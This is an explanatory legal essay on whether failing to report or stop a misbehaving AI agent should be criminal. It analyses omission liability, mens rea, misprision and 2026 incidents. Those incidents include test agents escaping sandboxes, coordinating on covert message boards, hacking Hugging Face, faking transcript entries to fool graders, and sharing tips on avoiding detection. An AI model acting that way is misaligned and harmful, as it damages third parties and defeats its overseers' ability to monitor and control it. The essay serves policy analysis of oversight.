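# Should It Be a Crime to Know an AI Agent Is Misbehaving and Fail to Report or Stop It?

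## What it means to punish someone for not acting

Criminal law mostly punishes people for what they do. It punishes them for doing nothing in a limited set of situations. Making it a crime to know that an AI agent is misbehaving and neither report nor stop it would add one more.

A hypothetical engineer is on call at an AI company while an agent works through a security test inside a closed network. At two in the morning, an alert shows that the agent has found a way onto the public internet. The engineer understands the alert and has the permissions to end the run, but she goes back to bed and tells nobody. By breakfast, the agent has copied passwords from another company's server. She wrote no malicious code and never told the agent to leave the network, so a prosecutor's case against her would rest entirely on her failure to act during those few hours. On-call staff at OpenAI faced a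 similar decision in June 2026, when they looked into an alert about agents moving through the network and let the evaluation continue, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Misbehaviour, misuse and bugs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps, without a person approving each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and stresses that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, act directly on the systems they connect to. A program that only writes answers in a chat window is not an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products, requires that an agent have write access to a computer and be able to choose tools. It leaves out products that companies use only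 internally, because it covers systems that outsiders can evaluate. That makes sense for a catalogue, but a criminal statute with the same scope would miss the engineer's case if her agent was an unreleased model under test.

An agent misbehaves when it acts outside what its operator (the company or person running it) authorised, whether or not harm follows. The engineer's agent was therefore misbehaving as soon as it reached the internet, before it accessed anybody's passwords. This definition doesn't require anyone to work out what the agent wanted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) for Google DeepMind, uses a different term, "misalignment", for an AI system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper acknowledges that this relies on a "very expansive notion" of knowing, which a jury would probably struggle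 to apply. A written instruction or a network setting is much easier to put in evidence than what an AI system knew. However, the operator may not have spelled out the limits. If the company told the agent to solve the test and did not mention the internet, the defence will argue that the agent did nothing unauthorised.

Misuse is a separate problem. A user who tells an agent to commit a crime is an ordinary defendant because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out, that user supplies both the criminal act and the intent. In the engineer's case, nobody at the company wanted a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control.

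Ordinary bugs are harder to separate from misbehaviour. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it. Loading the line was part of the agent's job, and it did the job badly. But a bug can also carry an agent outside its limits. A misconfigured firewall may be the only reason the engineer's agent got out, and that still counts as misbehaviour because the test is whether the agent went outside its limits, whatever the cause. This test also covers an agent that opens one file it had no permission to read, and few people would want to prosecute an employee for keeping quiet about that. A workable offence therefore also needs some threshold of danger.

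### Why the law usually leaves omissions alone

An omission is a failure to act. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on, allows punishment for an omission alone in two situations: the law defining the offence expressly says the omission is enough, or another law imposes a duty to act. Failing to file a tax return is an example of the first. In the second, a parent who lets an infant starve can be guilty of homicide because a separate law requires parents to feed their children. The Code also requires that the person was physically capable of the act. An engineer whose account cannot stop an AI agent is therefore not guilty of failing to stop it, though she can still call someone with the access to do so.

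Hawaii wrote the same rule into its code. The official commentary on the Hawaii State Legislature's *Penal liability based on an omission* (1972) calls omission liability "fraught with dangers" unless a legal duty limits it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-203* cites a case in which a court held a building owner guilty of manslaughter because visitors died after the owner recklessly failed to provide adequate fire exits, even though the duty to keep the premises safe came from civil law.

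There are decent reasons for the general reluctance to punish people for not acting. A failure to act can belong to everyone who might have stepped in, so it doesn't single out one person the way an act does. If the alert went to a channel with forty readers, forty people failed to respond. A duty to act also requires people to spend their time on a particular task, while a prohibition leaves them free to do anything else. Finally, it sounds odd to say that the engineer caused the theft, even though she could have prevented it, because the agent would have taken the same passwords if she had slept through the alert.

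How much weight these reasons deserve depends partly on what one thinks citizens owe each other. Ashworth, in *Positive Duties, Regulation and the Criminal Sanction*, imagines a "solidarity state", which obliges people to report crimes and to step in where they safely can, and an "individualist state", which leaves all of that to the police. He expects little enthusiasm for either, since critics say the first erodes trust and the second protects victims poorly. He suggests four factors for deciding when a duty is fair: how serious the potential harm is, whether it would otherwise stay secret, whether the person has a professional responsibility, and how close the person is to the danger. Most of these factors support imposing a duty on the engineer. Outsiders can't see into her company's test network, watching it is her job that night, and she may be the only person awake who knows. The remaining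 factor, seriousness, varies because some escaped agents could do a great deal of damage and others almost none.

The theory is also less settled than the textbooks suggest. In *Rethinking the Act Requirement*, Husak finds it remarkable that theorists agree so confidently that criminal law must have an act requirement when they have not resolved basic questions about it. In any case, the Model Penal Code expressly leaves room for legislatures to create new omission offences, so the argument is over whether they should create this one.

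### What a conviction adds

The engineer could face consequences for that night even without a criminal law. Her employer can dismiss her. The company whose passwords the agent took can sue for damages, and would most likely sue the employer, which has the money. A regulator with the right powers can seek a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state. This generally requires a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction and leaves no criminal record.

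Punishment is meant to impose a loss, whereas damages are meant to repair one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* gives the example of damages that leave the defendant no worse off than before, which could fully repair the loss but would fail as punishment. A guilty verdict also condemns the defendant, even before sentencing, by conveying that her conduct reflects badly on her. Depending on the crime, her record can bar her from certain professions, keep her out of other countries, and cut off her access to insurance or housing. The criminal process is also more coercive than a civil one. Police can arrest, search and detain her for questioning, and prosecutors can continue the case even if the victim would rather drop it.

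In exchange, the accused gets stronger protections, above all the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that a weaker standard would dilute "the moral force of the criminal law". The engineer also has a privilege against self-incrimination. Once she is a suspect, her lawyer will probably advise her to say nothing, even though her account is the one most needed to understand the escape.

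A law can require people to report something without making it a crime not to. English law requires professionals to report suspected female genital mutilation, but the statute provides no means of enforcement, and Ashworth assumes that professional disciplinary bodies would deal with breaches. Professionals who fail to report suspected money laundering, however, can face up to five years in prison under English law.

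### What the engineer had in mind

Mens rea is the guilty state of mind that an offence requires. The *Model Penal Code* defines four levels of mens rea, and strict liability offences don't require any of them.

- Purpose: the person's conscious object is to act in that way or to cause that result. The engineer lets the agent run because she wants it to break into the other company.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the relevant facts exist, or is practically certain of the result. The engineer reads the alert and understands that the agent is outside its network.
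- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The engineer thinks the alert may well be genuine, and lets the run continue because she wants the results by morning.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk and was not, in a gross departure from reasonable care. The engineer glances at the alert, takes it for the usual false alarm, and misses a line that any careful colleague would have caught.
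- Strict liability: the prosecution has no state of mind to prove. The engineer is guilty because the agent got out on her shift and she did not act, even if she had good grounds for thinking the alert false.

The Code reduces an offence that rests on strict liability to a "violation", which can bring a fine but is not a crime. It also defines negligence more narrowly than everyday usage does, requiring a gross departure from reasonable care, so an ordinary slip does not qualify.

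A drafter can easily get two of the Code's rules wrong. If a statute does not specify a state of mind, recklessness is enough. The state of mind also applies to each element of the offence separately, so a single word such as "knowingly" normally governs all of them. Suppose the engineer knows that the agent has left its network but has no idea that it is about to steal anything. She has a defence if the offence is "knowingly failing to report an agent that is endangering property", but she may not have one if the offence requires knowledge of the escape and only recklessness about the danger.

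The usual obstacle to prosecuting someone over an AI agent's actions is likely to be proving that the person knew about them. A legal commentary on Mondaq imagines a struggling hospital that tells its billing agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months the agent starts inflating the bills it sends to the government. That is health care fraud if someone does it "knowingly and willfully", but no human at the hospital did, and the staff were at worst negligent. The engineer did know, but she did not want the break-in to happen, so the usual law on accomplices does not cover her. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough to make someone an accomplice, because prosecutors have to show that the person meant to help.

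### Four possible offences

A legislature that wanted to punish the engineer or her employer could choose among four offences. In the table, the offences aimed at individuals are assumed to require knowledge.

| Offence | What the prosecution would have to prove | The engineer who went back to bed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to report | The agent misbehaved in a way the statute covers. She knew. She had a duty to tell an authority and did not tell it in time. | Guilty, if the duty falls on her personally |
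| Failure to stop | The agent was a danger of the kind the statute covers. She knew. She had the power and the duty to halt it and did not take reasonable steps. | Guilty, if the duty falls on her, since she had the permissions |
| Concealment | The event happened. She knew. She hid it by lying, destroying records or doing something similar. | Not guilty, unless she also deleted the alert |
| Failure to prevent | An agent that the company ran caused harm of the kind the statute covers. The company escapes only by showing that it took reasonable precautions. | Not a defendant; her employer is |

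Fire laws offer a close model for punishing silence and inaction. Under the New Jersey Courts' jury instruction *Failure to Control or Report a Dangerous Fire* (2003), the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew a fire was endangering life or a substantial amount of someone else's property. It must also prove that she either failed to take reasonable measures to control the fire, when she could have done so without substantial risk to herself, or failed to give a prompt alarm. Finally, it must prove that she knew she had a legal duty to fight or prevent the fire, that she started it (even lawfully) or agreed to its being lit, or that it was on property in her custody or control. Jurors may infer knowledge from the circumstances. Under a similar law for AI agents, a log entry showing that the engineer opened the alert at 2.04 would be strong evidence that she knew.

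Maine's version, in FindLaw's *Failure to control or report a dangerous fire*, requires no such connection where human life is in danger. Anyone who knows of such a fire must take reasonable measures to save life, so a passer-by can commit the offence. A similar AI law would reach a contractor or customer who happened to notice what the agent was doing. The two states also seem to differ on how much a person has to do. The New Jersey instruction, as worded, covers failing to fight the fire and failing to raise the alarm, so someone who does only the first has still failed to do the second. Where life is at risk, Maine lists warning the people in danger, controlling the fire and raising the alarm as alternatives. An engineer who ends the run at once and tells nobody might therefore be guilty under a law modelled on New Jersey's but innocent under one modelled on Maine's.

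Failure to stop is likely to be the harder charge to prove, because the jury has to decide whether a reasonable person would have stepped in. The answer is rarely in doubt with a fire, and the law excuses people who would risk getting burnt. Ending an agent's run puts nobody in physical danger, but it may destroy a week's work or take down a service that customers rely on, and the engineer may fear for her job if the alert turns out to be false. If a statute excused only "substantial risk to herself", it would be unclear whether any of these risks counted. The prosecution avoids this argument if it charges failure to report, and it need not show that a report would have helped.

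Concealment requires the defendant to do something, so it raises none of the usual worries about punishing omissions and is the easiest of the four to justify. It is also the narrowest, because it doesn't cover an engineer who reads the alert, says nothing and leaves every record in place.

The best-known failure-to-prevent offence is in the UK's Bribery Act 2010. As Ashworth describes, it makes a commercial organisation liable for failing to prevent bribery by an employee, agent or subsidiary, and the maximum sentence is an unlimited fine. Under an AI version of the offence, prosecutors would not have to prove what the engineer knew. Her evidence would still matter, because a company that claims to have taken reasonable precautions would have to explain why one tired person was watching the agent at two in the morning, and say whether she would have been in trouble for switching it off.

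## What staff at AI companies knew in the incidents of 2026

On the published evidence, an offence that required knowledge would apply to few of the people involved in the incidents of 2026. In most cases, nobody at the company seems to have noticed what its agents were doing. In the best-documented case, OpenAI staff noticed the agents' behaviour several times over six weeks but misjudged it. People appear to have known and kept quiet in only one episode, on a little-used German website, and OpenAI disputes part of that account.

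### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were doing ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had used an improvised message board to post more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The main source on what the humans did is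 the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or what it decided. The same day, other agents used strangers' leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, though OpenAI doesn't say that the team noticed. The technical report supports the claim that some employees saw the internet access, but it is unclear whether they understood how the agents had got online or how often it was happening. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, saying that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online.

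The next signal came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI has not published their reasons. One possible reason is that the test asked agents to hack things, so hacking on the company's own network may not have looked alarming. The staff probably didn't know how far it had gone. Agents had taken administrator control of the software service the day before, but the earliest date OpenAI gives for responders finding evidence of that is 5 July.

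Late on 4 July, the service failed under the traffic the agents had generated. The responders who investigated found the administrator-level takeover, took the service offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had put fixes in place and told the software's maker about the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Resuming them looks like the hardest decision in the sequence to defend, because responders now knew that agents under test had seized part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the existence and significance of the message board "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the July incident. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new board.

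On this account, nobody knew everything that had happened. The team in May had seen agents on the internet, the responders in June had seen them moving around the internal network, and the leaders in July had seen the takeover. The June responders had identified the message board eight days before the July incident, but the leaders in charge of that incident still didn't know about it. Because OpenAI's staff had failed to pass the information to one another, it's hard to say that any one of them knowingly withheld it.

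Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. No one at OpenAI knew this was happening, so no one there decided to allow it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company found out only a week later. Its records contained the evidence, though, including reasoning in which one agent called its own actions "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

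Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had accessed its data. On 19 July, at 12.03 UTC, a monitoring tool raised an alert about odd account activity on OpenAI's systems, but nobody yet connected this activity with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17.37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

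The link emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigation had also turned up one of OpenAI's server names. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July. Staff reported the incident quickly once they knew what had happened, so nobody could have been charged over those last two days under a failure-to-report offence with a deadline of a few days.

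### Reckless, or only clear in hindsight?

Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action after its researchers learned that agents had gone rogue. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". It says that staff did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board and the internet access.

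Hawley is right that staff saw agents go outside their limits on at least three occasions and that testing continued. Criminal recklessness also requires that a particular person was aware of the danger, which OpenAI denies when it says its staff did not understand the implications. OpenAI is under investigation by Congress and state attorneys general, so it has a reason to deny this, but the denial may well be true. The staff's behavior is consistent both with believing the test environment was buggy and with recognizing the danger but wanting the results.

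The documents needed to tell these apart are still private. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* lists the obvious gaps: why the evaluations restarted, who authorised the restart, and where, if anywhere, the late-May observation was reported. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October, and asked for internal communications. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. That reply is accurate but doesn't answer the charge.

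### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues cannot fill these gaps, because OpenAI set the terms of their work. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the late-May observation. It included the 27 June alert and the July outage, but virtually all the data the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not try to confirm it. OpenAI is therefore the only detailed source on each of the human decisions that matter here.

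Within those limits, the investigation seems to have been serious. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, questioned nine of its researchers and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. A stranger weakness is that they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, because they had far too much material to read themselves. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

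The investigators also found that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. As far as they could tell, all the faked entries were small tests. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. According to both accounts, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and not human staff, so an employee would struggle to claim that the agents had deliberately deceived him. A prosecutor using logs to show what staff could have seen would still have to prove that the logs were intact.

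Critics have mostly objected to the terms of the investigation. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that groups such as METR depend on the company's goodwill for access and must consider how hard to push. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained an "open question". Congress had not learned much more by early September. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the company's answers to its earlier questions "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs.

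Some of the missing evidence may not come out. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, and companies often use this arrangement to argue that an expert's work is legally privileged. A criminal investigation could compel other evidence, such as the on-call staff's messages, but it would also give them a reason to stop talking.

### Intrusions that companies found only later

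After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises, beginning in April. In the worst case, they reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew that the test machines had a working internet connection. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

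Staff at Anthropic and Irregular did not know about the incidents until the review. Their ignorance was avoidable, since Anthropic accepts that both companies could have checked transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In all four runs of the worst incident, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was a real system, but nobody at either company read this for months. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Anthropic's staff would not have committed an offence that required knowledge, but they might have committed one based on negligence.

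It is also difficult to call Claude's actions misbehaviour. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access and instructed it to find a hidden piece of data, but had set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model.

OpenAI's disclosure of 25 September also came out of a retrospective review, but described much less serious conduct. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the company's agents had collected public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the Commission's credentials, seen anything private or changed anything. The research lab Transluce separately found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude, unsuccessful hack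 on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Nothing published so far shows that staff knew of any of this at the time. Even if they had, an agent collecting public census data would fall well below any sensible threshold of danger.

In other cases, it is less clear who knew what, and when. Axios reported that Meta said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, but this does not establish when its staff found out. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test, so the first people to know may have worked for a contractor.

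### The German wiki

The case closest to staff knowing and staying silent came to light on 4 September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), OpenAI's agents turned a German programming wiki into another message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests and avoiding detection. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, beginning in May. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it secret while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face incident. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers.

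OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. It later acknowledged the incident but, as Nolan notes, did not say what it had known or when. The claim that staff knew therefore rests on anonymous sources and the suggestive fact that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

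If they are right, the employees did the most urgent thing. A failure-to-stop offence would not apply to them unless they had delayed. A concealment offence would require a lie or a destroyed record, and there is no public evidence of either. Representative Pat Ryan says that OpenAI refused to answer when he and Casar asked whether it knew of other cases like Hugging Face, but refusing to answer isn't lying. A failure-to-report offence might apply, but the facts are incomplete. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI sent it promptly, the company had told an authority and withheld the incident only from the public.

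## Whether existing criminal law already covers silence or inaction

Existing criminal law mostly doesn't cover silence or inaction. An engineer who learns that an AI agent has broken into another company's servers and does nothing has probably committed no crime under US federal law. The general offences apply to people who intend a break-in, help with one or hide one. The main exception is when she has a legal duty to act and the agent kills someone or physically destroys something. She may then be guilty of an ordinary crime such as manslaughter.

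### Hacking law when no human meant to hack

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its most relevant offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a human who knowingly used a previously unknown security flaw to get into another organisation's systems would be guilty. But as Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* points out, nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts therefore expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden.

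People who think charges are possible often cite Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a program that spread out of control and took down parts of the early internet. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) recounts that he caused the damage by accident and was still found guilty. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 held that he had to intend the access but not the damage. Morris had the necessary intent because he wrote his program to get into other people's computers. OpenAI's staff also wanted their agents to hack something, but the intended targets were part of a test.

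Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that the models had intent because they were deliberately trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. That fairly describes what the agents did, but it doesn't give a prosecutor anyone to charge. According to Giannini's *United States Report on Traditional Criminal Law Categories and AI*, which covers the law up to April 2022, US law does not treat an AI system as a person or as having legal capacity. A prosecutor would have to attribute the agent's purpose to a human or a company, and courts normally base a company's intent on that of its employees. One of the judges at a 2026 hearing asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" according to Stockopedia, a financial website.

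That hearing concerned Amazon's attempt to keep a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity off its site. In August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with Perplexity at a preliminary stage. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the customer who sends the agent to Amazon "accessed" Amazon's computers. An agent under test has no customer, so by the same reasoning the person accessing Hugging Face might be whoever started the run, but that person would still lack the intent. The ruling may not extend that far anyway, since *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judges confining it to the record before them.

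The law is less clear once someone knows what the agent is doing. Suppose the engineer reads the alert at 2.04, sees that the agent is inside another company's server, and goes back to bed. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that whether access is authorised depends on the circumstances at the moment of access. Each login after 2.04 could therefore be a new offence, and she could no longer plead ignorance. But knowing that something will happen is different from intending it, and in 1986 Congress deliberately changed this offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally" accessing a computer.

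She would also have to cause the access. A separate federal provision, quoted in the Sullivan opinion, punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if that person or someone else did it directly. This wording may apply even though an AI agent is not a person, because it depends on whether the act would be a crime if a human performed it. An engineer who reads the alert and gives the agent more computing time to finish the break-in might well be guilty, but one who reads it and goes to sleep has not caused the access in the ordinary sense.

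A recorded decision to continue testing falls somewhere between action and inaction. Prosecutors could treat the decision as an act, but they would still have to prove that whoever made it intended the agents to break into someone's systems. The fixes OpenAI made before it resumed testing in July suggest that its staff expected the agents to stay inside the test environment.

English law has a similar gap. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that, under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person must intend to secure access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

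Prosecutors also have discretion. TechCrunch, quoted by Techdirt, suggests that the Justice Department might be more eager to bring hacking charges if the agents had attacked critical infrastructure or belonged to a Chinese company. Neither fact would establish the missing intent, though greater harm might make prosecutors more willing to test the law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warning that "no one could be liable" even when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for.

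### Knowing about a crime and not helping

Under accomplice law, a person is generally guilty of aiding and abetting a crime only if they did something to help it and wanted it to succeed. Just Security compares two prosecutions that show what this requires in practice.

In 2014, prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with drug offences for carrying packages for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had warned it several times, and that it kept shipping even after police had arrested some of the pharmacies' owners. The judge doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally, and they dropped the case four days into the trial. Prosecutors had more success against the managers of Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements. Backpage staff had edited the ads to disguise what they were selling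 and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. The main charge was facilitating prostitution, which required a similar kind of intent.

An engineer who sees an alert and leaves the agent running is closer to FedEx. She would look more like Backpage if she rewrote the agent's instructions so that the monitoring tool stopped flagging it. Under the Model Penal Code, failing to prevent a crime can count as helping to commit it if the person had a legal duty to prevent it and wanted it to happen.

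Even an engineer who wanted the break-in could not be an accomplice in the usual sense unless someone else had committed a crime for her to assist. If the agent acted on its own, there may be no such person. If a human user is directing the agent to steal, anyone who deliberately helps that user can be an accomplice, but staff who merely know about the user's plans would not be.

### Misprision of felony

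Misprision of felony is the federal crime that sounds most like an offence of keeping quiet. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person who knows of a federal felony, "conceals" it and does not tell the authorities as soon as possible faces up to three years in prison. The prosecution must prove both the concealment and the failure to report. The Ninth Circuit's *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)*, a model instruction for juries, divides the offence into five elements:

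- Someone committed a federal felony.
- The defendant knew that it had happened.
- The defendant knew that it was a federal felony.
- The defendant did not notify a federal authority as soon as possible.
- The defendant did something to conceal it.

Under the instruction, "mere failure to report a federal felony is not a crime". The Ninth Circuit's opinion in the Sullivan case confusingly paraphrases the statute as if either concealing a felony or failing to report it were enough. The instruction, which the court's website shows as revised four months later, cites that opinion and still requires both concealment and failure to report.

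In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Ciambrone* (1984), the defendant told a Secret Service agent that he knew some counterfeiters, showed him sample banknotes, and refused to say more unless the agent paid him $15,000. The court overturned his conviction because everything he had said was true. It reasoned that he could have lawfully said nothing, and that telling the agent part of the story hid the crime no better than silence would have. Lying is different because it can mislead investigators. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the misprision conviction of a woman whose false statement concealed her husband's part in a bank robbery.

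One court has been more willing to convict for silence. *Criminal Law—First Circuit Allows Guilty Plea for Misprision to Stand* (2008) describes how the First Circuit let a guilty plea stand without proof of any act of concealment. But the court was reviewing only for obvious errors, and a legal digest by Norton Tooby cites a 1980 Supreme Court footnote that requires such an act. A prosecutor would be unwise to rely on the ruling to charge an engineer who stayed silent.

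The requirement that a defendant know the crime was a felony also protects most engineers. Kellogg Hansen's *9th Circ. Raises The Bar On Misprision Of A Felony* (2024) explains that the Ninth Circuit established this requirement in the case of a woman named Olson, who concealed another person's false statements by repeating inflated equipment valuations in later reports to the Department of Agriculture. Defendants need not know the exact sentence, but they must know that the crime is punishable by more than a year in prison. An engineer can hardly know this about an AI agent's intrusion when lawyers disagree about whether it is a crime.

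The most serious obstacle to a misprision charge is that there may be no felony to conceal. The prosecution has to show that somebody committed and completed one. If no human had the intent that hacking law requires, and the agent isn't a person who can commit a crime, there was no felony. A security manager who deletes the evidence of a break-in by her own company's agent is therefore probably not guilty of misprision, though she could be if a human hacker had carried out the same break-in. She might still be guilty of obstructing an investigation.

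### Uber's security chief

Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber over a 2014 data breach. Sullivan helped run Uber's response, and on 4 November 2016 he testified under oath about how the company protected its data.

Ten days later, hackers emailed Sullivan to say that they had broken in again. They had taken records on about 57 million users and 600,000 driver's licence numbers. According to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*, he told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", and instructed staff to tell anyone outside the security team that "this investigation does not exist". Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin to sign non-disclosure agreements, which falsely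 stated that they had taken no data. When a new chief executive asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan lied to him and later to the company's outside lawyers. The new management found out anyway and made the breach public that November.

In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of misprision and of obstructing the FTC's investigation. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) describes him as probably the first security executive to face criminal charges for mishandling a data breach. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and 200 hours of community service, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Uber CSO Joe Sullivan Avoids Prison Time Over Data Breach Cover-Up*. The Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* reports that he was also fined $50,000.

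On appeal, Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in March 2025, holding that Uber could not grant permission after the fact. It also found that he knew he was dealing with a felony, since he had once worked in a unit that prosecuted computer hacking. The court amended its opinion that November and refused to rehear the case. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

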